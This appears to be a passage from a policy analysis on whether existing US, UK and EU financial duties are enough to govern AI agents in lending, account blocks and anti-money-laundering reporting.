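The fraud exception could be hard to apply to agents that do several jobs. If the self-employed electrician applied to a lender in the EU and an agent refused her because it misread her income, that would be a high-risk decision. If the agent instead stopped her application because her old and new addresses didn't match, the lender might argue that the agent was detecting fraud, though she would still go without the van. A lender could avoid the argument by applying the high-risk duties to the whole agent.

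### Whether existing duties are enough

The case for relying on existing law is that it already holds banks responsible for results. A US lender must give accurate reasons for refusing credit, whether an employee or an agent wrote them. UK banks owe the Consumer Duty to every retail customer. The penalties for Bank of America's filter and Equifax's wrong scores did not require a law on AI. A bank would be unlikely to escape a similar penalty by replacing the filter with an agent.

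Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, makes a similar case for the United States in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*. He accepts that recent federal guidance stopped short of rules for AI but argues that examiners have tools they can use. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the exclusion in SR 26-2 suggests the technology is changing too fast for a fixed framework, and that it is not permission to leave agents ungoverned.

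Detailed rules also have a practical disadvantage, because they go out of date in a way that broad duties don't. If regulators had specified tests in 2024, when few banks had agents, the tests would probably have measured chatbots' answers and missed unauthorised payments.

Critics reply that a duty to achieve good outcomes doesn't specify how much testing a bank should do beforehand. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the US agencies for leaving bankers to work out the controls for agents themselves. State attorneys general went further in September, warning Congress that AI threatens the financial system. They want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, according to Pape (2026) in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

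Rules written for human decisions can also fit agents badly. A UK bank executive can defend themselves by showing that they took reasonable steps to prevent a breach. For a team of analysts, the familiar steps are training, supervision and checking a sample of files. Nobody has settled what steps are reasonable for an agent that gives different answers after a supplier's update. One executive might keep the agent from acting alone, another might accept the supplier's own test results, and both could call their steps reasonable.

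Money-laundering law raises a similar difficulty because the UK duty to report falls on people who know or suspect that someone is laundering money, or have reasonable grounds to. If an agent closes an alert and no employee reads the file, it is unclear whose suspicion counts. The "reasonable grounds" test partly resolves this, but a court would still have to decide what an employee should have learned from a file that only software had opened.

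Which side has the stronger case depends on the job. Existing duties work best for account blocks, because customers notice at once and complain. They work less well for credit, where wrongful refusals are hard to detect, and worst for suspicious activity reports, which customers rarely learn about. The case for adding testing requirements is therefore strongest for reporting, but neither the EU's high-risk rules nor the Bank of England's planned work on agents covers it.
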